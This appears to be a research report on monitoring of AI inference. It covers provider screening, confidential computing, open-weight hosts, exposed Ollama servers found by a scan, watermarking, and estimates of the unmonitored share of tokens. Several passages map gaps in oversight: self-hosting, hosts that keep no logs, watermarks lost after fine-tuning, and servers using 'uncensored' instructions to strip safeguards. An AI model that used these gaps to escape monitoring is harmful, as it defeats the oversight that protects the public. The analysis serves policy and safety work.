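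These designs probably work almost as well as review by the provider for a large, regulated company whose main worries are stolen keys and rogue employees, and the company's own knowledge may even improve investigations. The designs are much weaker against a customer who intends harm, so the provider's choice of customers matters more than it did when its staff could read flagged conversations.

### What customers can use now

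Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November, nearly three months after announcing it. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with support on Microsoft's cloud still to come. Claude on Bedrock and on Google's managed service differs from the bank example in that the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment. These arrangements don't determine how Google treats data from its own Gemini models.

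AWS gives eligible customers ZDR until December 31, 2026. After that, it will keep all traffic to the models concerned for up to 30 days for automated checks, and it plans to let customers hold the keys and supply the storage. AWS says that when an account set to keep nothing calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock returns an error instead of an answer. This prevents a programmer from accidentally giving up the company's ZDR.

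OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August, including Microsoft and Databricks, and planned to start a wider rollout in September. By late November it was part of a business package called Private Intelligence, but there is no public figure for how many customers use it. Private Safety Processing doesn't apply to consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had ZDR.

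Neither company's announcement gives the share of its traffic under ZDR. Anthropic's consultations on EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, but that doesn't show how many of them have ZDR or how many tokens they send. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether live screening is the only check on 2% of hosted use or on 40%.

### Hardware that the operator cannot read

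Under ordinary ZDR, the customer has only the provider's promise that nobody looks at a request while the machine processes it. Confidential computing offers a technical guarantee. The chip encrypts the memory that a program uses, so an administrator who inspects the machine sees only scrambled data.

The customer still needs to know which program is running, and can check this through a procedure called remote attestation. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software the customer trusts. If they match, it sends the request, encrypted so that only that software can read it.

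Apple has used a version of this since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software Apple has recorded in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple built the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent its own staff from accessing them.

On November 25, OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company is adding computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. Faisal also cautions that such a system is only as trustworthy as the hardware attestation behind it, since a flaw in the chip could expose everything.

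A provider can still screen use live on sealed hardware by running a classifier next to the model, inside the sealed environment, and receiving only the classifier's result. Attestation would let a customer or regulator confirm that the classifier is running, which could have revealed a fault like the one that left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers switched off for contractors. If a provider sealed a model without a classifier, its use would be as unmonitored as use on a private laptop, although the provider could still close the account.

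Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these techniques, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. If a classifier wrongly blocks a chemist, for example, no employee can open the conversation to check. After a real attack, investigators may have only the classifier's verdicts. And each time the provider improves the classifier, the software's fingerprint changes, so customers have to decide whether to trust the new version. That could slow the quick fixes that are among the main advantages of a hosted model.

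Classified government networks are separate from the public internet, so a developer's usual monitoring staff can't see requests on them. If the developer's classifiers run inside the network, they can still screen each request, and employees with security clearance could review the records if the agency allows it. An agency that runs the model alone is in the same position as a company that self-hosts.

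## Who could monitor an open-weight model after release?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. It can see requests that customers send to its own service, but not requests to anyone else's copy. Other companies are involved with many of those copies, and each could do some monitoring. One may run K3 for paying customers, another may rent out servers, and a third may host the weights for download. A firm that builds a product on K3 can also read what its users type.

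### Companies that run open models

An outside provider can monitor the most, because requests pass through its machines in readable form. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when the weights came out (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Providers ban misuse in broad terms. Fireworks forbids fraud, the promotion of violence, and anything that "may be harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)", according to the copy of its terms in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*. Together AI's customers agree not "to develop weapons or malware", according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions*. Neither clause commits the company to check for violations.

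Fireworks and Together AI keep little that they could check later. Fireworks doesn't store conversations by default, except in its Responses API, which keeps them whole for up to 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Fireworks often deletes these within about an hour. Together AI now turns on zero data retention (ZDR) by default for new organisations, though its older *Privacy and security* page described the opposite default. Under ZDR, Together AI still records the number of tokens, the model and the time of each request. From these records, it could tell that a customer sent two million tokens to K3 overnight, but not whether the customer was translating manuals or writing malware.

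Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't prevent live screening, but Together AI has offered screening as an option for the customer. Its *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could add a safety classifier from Meta to any open model with one extra setting in a request. That helps an honest firm whose own users may misbehave, but a criminal would leave the setting out.

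AWS does more to stop child sexual abuse material. Its Bedrock service may automatically check images and, if one appears to contain such material, block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities. If AWS detects other possible violations, it may email the customer to ask how they are using the service, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. So a company that hosts open models can run automatic checks and act on the results when it has a strong enough reason.

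A developer can also influence outside providers through its licence. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot could make screening a condition of that agreement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that open-weight developers increasingly include standard use restrictions in their licences. But a licence works only if the developer can identify the user and the user has something to lose, so it is much more likely to work against a large provider than against an anonymous person with a downloaded copy.

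### Companies that rent out servers

A company that only rents out servers doesn't handle the requests, but it does restrict what customers may do. AWS forbids illegal activity, incitement to violence and attacks on other computers, and says it "may investigate any suspected violation". CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) "reserves the right to take remedial action" against customers.

Cloud providers often have to rely on outsiders to alert them to possible misuse. AWS asks people who report hostile network traffic for logs with the addresses, ports and times, and people who report spam for the email itself. This can work when misuse reaches a victim who notices. If someone uses a model on a rented server to write and send 100,000 fraudulent emails, some of the recipients will probably complain. But no outsider has anything to report when someone asks the same model how to grow a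 dangerous virus.

A server company could also ask for identification and a stated purpose before it rents out enough chips to run a very large model. That would discourage some criminals, but the same chips can train models or simulate the weather, so the size of a rental is weak evidence of how the customer will use it.

A cloud company can screen a customer's model if the company also runs the software that serves it. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers for models that customers have built from Amazon's Nova models. The classifiers look for harmful content, and no AWS employee sees the prompts or answers. AWS could presumably offer the same service for K3, but it could not easily impose it on customers who rent an empty server and install K3 themselves.

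That leaves the organisation that deploys the model. AWS makes its customers responsible for their own users and requires them to suspend a user's access if they become aware of a violation. NVIDIA (2026), which offers a trial version of K3, tells organisations to put their own guardrails in place before they deploy it. An employer or app company is well placed to do this. But a duty to act on known violations doesn't require a firm to look for them, and a firm that keeps no logs will discover very few.

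### Which models need a data centre

Whether any of these companies is involved depends largely on the size of the model. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. This takes roughly

number of weights × bytes per weight.

Developers commonly publish weights that take up two bytes (16 bits) each. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight as a less precise number, often in half a byte (4 bits), which reduces the model's quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB at two bytes per weight, but 4 GB at half a byte. A laptop with 16 GB of memory also needs room for its operating system and other programs, so only the compressed version fits.

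The table below assumes three machines: that laptop, a workstation with 96 GB of memory on its graphics card, and a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total.

| Model | Memory at two bytes per weight | Memory at half a byte per weight | Smallest machine for the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4 GB | Laptop |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Workstation |
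| gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Workstation |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 810 GB | about 203 GB | Server |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Two servers |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* confirms that the company released the model's 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. The download is 1,560 GB, which is larger than the table suggests. The format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, bringing the total to about 1,490 GB. Most of the remaining 70 GB or so probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot didn't compress, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists.

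A computer also needs memory for the conversation. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide for software that runs models on servers, gives a pre-release estimate of at least 1,680 GB. One H200 server is too small, so the set-up uses two, with 16 chips and 2,256 GB in total. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes the same number of chips. The alternative is a single machine with eight newer GB300 chips, which have about 2,300 GB in total. NVIDIA used these chips for its test. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, presumably to serve many customers efficiently.

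Cheaper hardware might be enough for one user. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. About 104 billion of its weights are active at a time, but the next token may need different ones, so the computer has to store them all. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a proposal on Hugging Face, suggests keeping most of the weights in the ordinary memory of an old server, with help from a graphics chip. At half a byte per weight, 104 billion weights take up 52 GB. If the server can read 400 GB a second from its memory, it could write at most about eight tokens a second without the graphics chip. That's much too slow for a business with thousands of customers, but fast enough for one person to ask a few dangerous questions.

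Monitoring is therefore most practical for the largest open-weight models. Most people who use K3 probably depend on a company with data-centre hardware, and a government or developer could contact those companies. Nobody can contact the owner of every laptop that runs an 8-billion-weight model.

### What a scan of the internet found

Outsiders can see some self-hosted models because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on your own machine. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet send it requests.

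For *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS searched for such machines over 293 days with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Many servers were open only briefly, and the roughly 36% that appeared just once accounted for less than 1% of the observations. About 23,000 servers (13%) were persistent, each appearing more than 100 times and together accounting for nearly 76% of the observations.

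The models on these servers were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26% of servers, and 72% of the compression formats the researchers observed were 4-bit. These figures are consistent with the memory calculation for people with ordinary hardware.

Just over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software, for instance to run code or search files. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when a server also lacks a password, because a stranger could use the model to reach private data. But the advertisement shows only that an installed model supports tool calls, not that the owner has connected any tools, so the share of servers that could do something outside the chat may be much lower.

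The researchers found 201 servers using standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards. This is a minimum, because they could see only instructions that a server revealed. They also couldn't have spotted every model whose refusals someone had removed by fine-tuning.

The owners of these servers could screen requests but may not know that strangers are sending any. An attacker can use such a server to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. About a third of the servers were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disconnect a customer's machine. Another third were on home and telecoms networks, where SentinelLABS points out that such controls often don't exist. For 16%, the researchers couldn't determine the type of network. Cloud companies could at least scan their own networks for open Ollama servers and warn the owners, without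 reading anyone's prompts.

The study can't show how many people run models privately, because a scan can't detect Ollama running on a laptop with its default setting or a company server behind a firewall. There could be far more of these than open servers.

The total of 175,108 may also overstate the number of real open servers. Home internet addresses can change, so one machine may be counted several times. Some servers are probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 open Ollama servers on one day in September 2025. Over half were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those offered so many services that they looked like honeypots. After Censys removed such machines, about 10,600 remained. It sent them two simple questions, and only about 1,500 answered either one.

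The two studies disagree less than their totals suggest. SentinelLABS and Censys averaged about 24,700 observations a day. If they recorded each open server about once a day, that average is close to the one-day count of 21,100, which includes likely honeypots. The number of real servers open at any one time may therefore be closer to 10,000 than to 175,000.

Neither count measures use. One server may sit idle for months while another processes a billion tokens, and both count as one.

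### Sites that distribute models

Hugging Face and similar sites can see which account uploaded a model and how often people downloaded it. They can remove models that break their rules, but Casper and colleagues note that the sites struggle to identify such models reliably. People can also re-upload a removed model under another name.

The number of modified models is uncertain. Casper and colleagues say only that "thousands" of text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled. A site could search for labels such as "uncensored", but uploaders choose the labels, and a company that has weakened a model's refusals by accident won't know to label it. The search could also count one model five times if it appears in different compressed formats. Casper and colleagues expect that a system for tracking all derived models would have to handle up to thousands of uploads a day.

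Download counts don't measure use either. The scan by SentinelLABS and Censys suggests that many people download several models, try them and leave them unused on the disk. The average number of models per observation rose from three to four between March and the end of the year, and a few servers had 20 or more. Servers on home and telecoms networks tended to hold more models but were less often running one when the researchers checked.

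### Tracing a model or its output

Provenance methods are meant to identify where a model or a piece of text came from. They can't show who is using a model, but they could help investigators after an incident.

One such method, a text watermark, hides a statistical pattern in a model's answers. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key to mark half of the possible tokens as "green" and makes those slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of text without a watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If 140 are green, the count is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance.

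Users of an open-weight model can avoid this watermark, like a separate safety classifier, by running the model with other software that leaves it out. Researchers have therefore tried to build watermarks into the weights, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for tracing text can become undetectable after common changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging two models.

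Heritage inference tests whether one model was derived from another, and it needs no watermark. A fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close to the original's, while separately trained models have unrelated weights, so a statistical test can show whether one model probably came from the other. Testing a single pair takes little computation, and a distribution site could use the test to find copies of a model it had removed. But comparing 2,000 new uploads with one another takes nearly two million tests, and a full search would also have to include all the older models. Current tests are also less reliable for merged models with several parents, models trained on another model's answers, and models whose origins someone has deliberately hidden.

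In proof of training, a developer uses cryptography to prove how it trained a model, for instance that it left out certain data. This currently takes too much computation to be practical for large models, and a proof about the original model doesn't cover what someone does with it later.

Developers don't seem to have made provenance methods a priority. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and none of the reports mentioned such methods. The methods that work best so far could help a site enforce its rules or a developer enforce its licence, but they wouldn't alert anyone to misuse on a private machine.

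### Privacy and cost

Making companies monitor more would reduce privacy for everyone who uses their services. Some customers choose open-weight models because they don't want another company to read their medical records or source code. This objection is strongest for server companies, which would have to inspect requests by putting software inside machines that customers expect to control. A thief or government could then exploit the same access. Confidential computing could also prevent the inspection. An outside provider that runs the model for customers already processes their requests, so a classifier that blocks harmful answers and keeps no record would intrude much less.

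Such a classifier adds proportionally less computing when the model it protects is larger. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, which is about 208 billion for K3 and 14 billion for a classifier with 7 billion weights, such as the one Together AI offered in 2023. Screening every token would therefore add about 7% to the computing for K3, but nearly 90% for a model with 8 billion weights. A linear probe, like the one Anthropic tested, would need far less computing. An outside provider has the weights, so it could train a probe for K3 and share it with other providers.

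Staff may cost more than computing. Suppose a provider gets about 5,000 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example. If an employee needed five minutes to check each one, the provider would need about 52 people working eight-hour days. It could avoid most of that expense by blocking answers automatically without staff review, but it would then miss patterns that appear across many requests.

Competition makes it hard for one provider to accept these costs alone. Willison noted that most of the seven providers charged the same for K3 as Moonshot did, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a customer who dislikes screening can easily switch to another provider of the same model. If all large providers were required to screen, none would lose customers to the others for doing so, though some customers would move to a provider abroad or run a smaller model themselves.

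## How much inference is unmonitored?

In mid-2026, roughly 15% of the tokens that AI models processed were probably unmonitored, meaning that nobody but the user screened the requests or could review them. The true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 47%, mainly because nobody counts the tokens that organisations process with open-weight models on their own servers.

### The formula

To estimate the share, multiply the volume on each route by the fraction of it that is unmonitored, add up the results, and divide by the total volume:

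share = (V₁ × u₁ + V₂ × u₂ + …) / (V₁ + V₂ + …).

V is the number of tokens a route processes per day, and u is the fraction of those tokens that no provider monitors. The unmonitored share of all tokens is the sum of V × u across routes, divided by the sum of V. If hosted services process 90 tokens a day and screen all of them, and private laptops process 10 with no monitoring, the share is (90 × 0 + 10 × 1) / 100, or 10%.

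The same formula gives the share hidden from developers if u is the fraction that the model's developer can't see, and the share with live screening only if u is the fraction that a provider screens live but doesn't record. Adding the three shares would count some tokens twice, because a request on a private laptop is both unmonitored and hidden from the developer.

### What the largest companies report

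Google announced at its developer conference in May 2026 that its products processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). That is about 107 trillion a day, including tokens from features that people don't ask for, such as the AI summaries above search results. Google's APIs handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, about a quarter of the total.

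Use of the APIs has grown quickly since then. Google's chief executive reported about 22 billion tokens a minute in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 32 billion for late October, which is about 46 trillion a day. If use of Google's other products had stayed level since May, its total would now be about 125 trillion tokens a day.

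ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports an even larger number, with its Doubao models processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, over ten times as many as a year before (证券时报, *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布*, 2026). Any global estimate that leaves out China therefore misses one of the largest known sources of AI use.

According to the same article, large models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, 49.5% of them on ByteDance's cloud. ByteDance's share averages about 2.6 trillion a day, but Doubao was already processing up to 18 trillion a day by the middle of that year. If the two counts are comparable, most of Doubao's volume comes from ByteDance's own apps. If ByteDance also had 49.5% of all use in China, the national total in June 2026 would be about 360 trillion a day. The real total is probably lower, because few other Chinese companies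 have consumer apps as large as ByteDance's.

OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's traffic by the venture capital firm a16z. Google's API volume grew by about 38% in the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's had grown at that quarterly rate since October, it would have reached about 20 trillion tokens a day by June. A range of 20 to 40 trillion allows for faster growth.

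ChatGPT adds to that. OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* gives the number of users but not how much they use the app. At an average of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per user per day, a billion users would use 10 to 50 trillion tokens a day.

### Estimating Anthropic and the cloud companies

Anthropic's token volume has to be estimated from its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), or about $90 million a day. At an assumed average price of $1.50 per million tokens, customers bought 60 trillion tokens a day. The estimate falls to 30 trillion if the average was $3 and rises to 120 trillion if it was $0.75. The true average depends on how much people use their subscriptions and what share of tokens qualifies for discounts.

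Some of those tokens never reach Anthropic, because cloud companies run Claude on their own systems. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the chips outside clouds use to run Claude equal roughly 25% of those Anthropic uses itself. It estimates that the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models at the end of 2025 may also have equalled about 25% of all the chips OpenAI used itself, and at most 50%.

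OpenAI used about half of its own computing in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rest went to research and training. So for every 50 units of computing that OpenAI used to answer requests, Microsoft used about 25, or about a third of all inference on OpenAI's models. At Epoch AI's upper limit, Microsoft's share was half. If Anthropic divides its computing in a similar way, about a third of Claude's inference also runs on clouds where Anthropic can't see it.

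### Companies that host open-weight models

Reports put Fireworks' volume at either 25 or 40 trillion tokens a day. Volume is harder to estimate for Together AI and the many smaller hosts, and 40 trillion a day for all of them combined is little more than a guess.

OpenRouter handled about 250 trillion tokens a month in mid-2026, or 8 trillion a day, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, which is investor research, not a company report. This volume doesn't belong in the sum because OpenRouter passes requests on to providers such as Fireworks and OpenAI, which already count them.

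### How much could people run themselves?

No company sees all self-hosted use, but the number of chips in the world sets a loose upper limit on it. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip.

An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second at most. Suppose it reaches 20% of that while running a model with 30 billion active weights, which needs about 60 billion operations per token. It then processes

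200 trillion / 60 billion ≈ 3,300 tokens a second,

or 288 million a day. If self-hosting organisations used 1% of the world's chips this way, they would process about 46 trillion tokens a day. If they used 5%, they would process 230 trillion, more than ByteDance.

So we can't conclude from the number of chips that self-hosting is small. Surveys and spending data don't help much either. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Among Ramp customers that spend money on AI, 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. But a firm that runs a model on its own servers doesn't pay such a platform, and the data doesn't cover most countries. The estimate below uses 50 trillion tokens a day, with a range of 10 to 230 trillion.

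The openly accessible Ollama servers that researchers found on the internet would add very little. If 25,000 of them each generated 50 tokens a second all day, they would produce about 0.1 trillion tokens.

Laptops and phones probably don't add much either. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second from memory can generate about 25 tokens a second with a compressed 8-billion-weight model, or 90,000 in an hour. Generating 100 trillion tokens a day would take 1.1 billion such laptops, each running for an hour a day. Laptops process prompts faster than they generate answers, so this estimate somewhat understates how many tokens they could process.

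People have downloaded Google's Gemma models, which are small enough for such devices, more than 900 million times, according to Pichai. Even if every download went to a separate device that processed 20,000 tokens a day, the total would be 18 trillion tokens a day, about a sixth of Google's own volume. A more realistic guess is that 100 million devices run local models of any kind. At the same rate, they would process 2 trillion tokens a day.

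### The inputs

All volumes are for mid-2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Input | Trillion tokens a day (range) | Date of evidence | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 107 | May 2026 | Google, reported by eWeek | Good, but includes automatic features |
| ByteDance's Doubao | 180 | June 2026 | ByteDance, reported by 证券时报 | Good, but with little detail |
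| OpenAI's API | 30 (20–40) | October 2025 | a16z, projected forward | Fair |
| ChatGPT | 25 (10–50) | September 2026 | OpenAI's user count and an assumed volume per user | Poor |
| Claude, including on outside clouds | 60 (30–120) | First half of 2026 | Revenue from Rijo and an assumed price | Poor |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | 25 (10–55) | End of 2025 | Ratio from Epoch AI | Poor |
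| Other developers' own services, including Meta, xAI and the rest of China | 100 (50–250) | None | Assumption | Very poor |
| Fireworks | 30 (25–40) | 2026 | Conflicting reports | Poor |
| Together AI and other hosts of open-weight models | 40 (10–110) | None | Assumption | Very poor |
| Self-hosting on servers | 50 (10–230) | End of 2025 | Chip count from Epoch AI and an assumed share | Very poor |
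| Laptops and phones | 2 (0.5–10) | July 2026 | Assumed number of devices and volume per device | Poor |

We next decide what fraction of each route to count as unmonitored. On a developer's own service, the developer screens requests or could review them, so the fraction is zero. The same goes for closed models on a cloud company's systems. Among outside hosts of open-weight models, Fireworks stores no conversations by default and Together AI leaves screening to the customer, so more than half of the volume may be unmonitored.

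The estimate treats an organisation that hosts its own model as the user and counts all self-hosted use as unmonitored. This is debatable when a firm logs what its staff ask. If employers monitored half of the self-hosted volume, counting that as monitoring would lower the overall unmonitored share from 15% to 11%.

| Route | Trillion tokens a day (range) | Unmonitored | Hidden from the developer | Screened live, not recorded |
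|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and APIs | 480 (390–710) | 0% | 0% | 4% (1–12%) |
| Closed models run by a cloud company | 45 (20–90) | 0% | 100% | 50% (20–80%) |
| Open-weight models run by an outside provider | 70 (35–150) | 60% (20–90%) | 100% | 20% (5–40%) |
| Self-hosting on servers | 50 (10–230) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Laptops and phones | 2 (0.5–10) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The fractions in the last column are the least reliable figures, because no company publishes how much of its traffic is under ZDR. The 4% comes from assuming that about 100 trillion of the 480 trillion tokens go through APIs that businesses use, and that a fifth of those tokens are under ZDR.

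### Three estimates by tokens

The unmonitored volume is 70 × 0.6 + 50 + 2, or 94 trillion tokens a day, which is about 15% of the 647 trillion total. Setting every input to the value that makes the share smallest gives 2%, and setting every input to the value that makes it largest gives 47%. Both extremes are unlikely, since all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

Developers can't see about 167 trillion tokens a day, or 26% of the total (range 8% to 55%). This share is larger than the first mainly because it includes Claude on AWS and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

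Providers screen about 9% of tokens live without recording them, with a range of 1% to 28%. This share doesn't overlap with the unmonitored share, so adding the two suggests that nobody but the user has a record of about 23% of tokens.

### Why marketplaces mislead

Many claims about the rise of open-weight models rely on data from marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which publish detailed figures frequently. Most of the largest companies publish only a single number occasionally.

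Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs such a marketplace, called AI Gateway. Open-weight models processed 11% of its tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July they processed 36% of tokens but received only 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

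Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 62% of tokens, but that was the share on a single day, August 22. The average over the latest two months was about half. Some comparisons pair the 62% with the 8.6% of spending, which covers all of July. Mixing the two periods makes the gap between tokens and spending look bigger than either month's data supports.

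A marketplace's traffic also excludes the largest apps, because people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao send their requests straight to the developer. AI Gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. Even 90 trillion would be less than 3% of what Google alone processed in May.

Marketplace customers are unusual too. They can change models by editing one line of code, and many do when a cheaper one comes out. Google's share of AI Gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. Nothing suggests that Google's overall volume collapsed in those months, and its API traffic grew.

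A few heavy users can also dominate a count of tokens. Between August and November 2026, Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* ranked models by how many teams used them, and nine of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The ranking by tokens can look very different if a few teams run cheap models around the clock.

Finally, open-weight tokens on a marketplace may still be monitored. Vercel's count covers four companies that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). When Moonshot itself answers a request to Kimi K3, it can see the request, just as OpenAI can see one to ChatGPT. The count may therefore overstate the share of open-weight use that is hidden. It may also understate total open-weight use, because it leaves out models from other developers, such as gpt-oss.

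### Counting by spending

The unmonitored share is much smaller when measured by spending, because open-weight models are cheap. On AI Gateway in July, their tokens cost about a seventh as much as those from the leading closed developers. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens for coding, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

If open-weight models received 8.6% of all spending on inference, and 60% of that went to hosts that neither screen nor keep records, about 5% of spending would be on unmonitored use. The 8.6% is an imperfect estimate because Vercel values every request at the list price and its customers aren't typical. If the open-weight share were under 4%, as it was in June, and 20% of it were unmonitored, less than 1% of spending would be on unmonitored use. If the share doubled again after July and 90% of it were unmonitored, the figure would be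 about 15%.

This calculation leaves out self-hosting, because organisations that self-host pay for servers rather than tokens. Including their server costs wouldn't change the result much. At $3 an hour per H100, processing 50 trillion tokens a day would cost about $12 million a day, while Anthropic alone received $90 million a day in the first half of the year.

Measured by spending, the share of use hidden from developers is larger than the share that no provider monitors, but company accounts make the hidden share hard to measure. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue. When a customer spends $1 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI records only its cut of about 20 cents. Suppose customers spend $10 billion with OpenAI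 directly and $5 billion through Microsoft. A third of the spending would then be on use hidden from OpenAI, but its accounts would show $11 billion in revenue, only 9% of it from Microsoft's cloud.

Epoch AI's computing estimates avoid this problem. If three-quarters of all spending goes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a third of that pays for models run by cloud companies, then 25% of all spending is on use hidden from those two developers. Adding open-weight models that other companies host brings the total to about 30%, with a range of roughly 15% to 55%.

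### Counting by computing power

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research and training as well as inference:

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

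Together, the five developers used 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running. The 16 million figure assumes that buyers took three months to install new chips. If they took six, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half.

Most of the other 62% of AI computing probably isn't running language models for unknown users, so 62% isn't an estimate of the unmonitored share. Epoch AI lists smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics among the likely uses. Google and Meta also use a lot of computing to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people. ByteDance isn't one of the five, although its models process more tokens than those of any other company in the table of inputs.

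A better comparison includes only the computing used for inference. If all five developers use half of their computing for inference, as OpenAI did, that comes to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models add about 0.7 million. At 288 million tokens per chip per day, ByteDance would need another 0.6 million, and the 94 trillion unmonitored tokens would need about 0.33 million. The unmonitored share is therefore about 7% of all four amounts combined, with a range of 1% to 23%.

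The same method puts the share hidden from developers at about 23%, with a range of 11% to 43%. Both shares may be too high, because they compare tokens from mid-2026 with chips from the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added many chips since then.

The comparison also gives a rough check on the token estimates. At 288 million tokens per chip per day, the services of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the clouds that resell closed models, would need about 0.9 million chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 3 million. Part of the difference is expected, because the leading models have more than the 30 billion active weights assumed here and providers keep spare chips for busy hours. But the closed developers may also process more tokens than estimated, which would make the unmonitored share smaller.

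### Which unknown matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one affects the unmonitored share of tokens:

| Input changed | From | To | Unmonitored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting on servers, trillion tokens a day | 10 | 230 | 9% to 33% |
| Open-weight volume at outside providers, trillion tokens a day | 35 | 150 | 12% to 20% |
| Unmonitored fraction at outside providers | 20% | 90% | 10% to 18% |
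| Developers' own services, trillion tokens a day | 710 | 390 | 11% to 17% |
| Laptops and phones, trillion tokens a day | 0.5 | 10 | 14% to 16% |

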